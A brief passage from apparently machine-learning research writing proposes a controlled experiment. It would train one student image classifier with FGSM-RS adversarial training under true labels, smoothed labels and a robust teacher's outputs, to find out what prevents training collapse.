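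A useful test would train the same student with FGSM-RS at perturbation budgets from 8/255 to 16/255, using the true labels, smoothed labels and a robust teacher's outputs in turn. All three versions would need the same loss on clean and attacked images, the same schedule and several seeds. If only the teacher's outputs prevented the collapse, the likely reason would be the information in them. If all three versions avoided it, the likely reason would be the loss they share.
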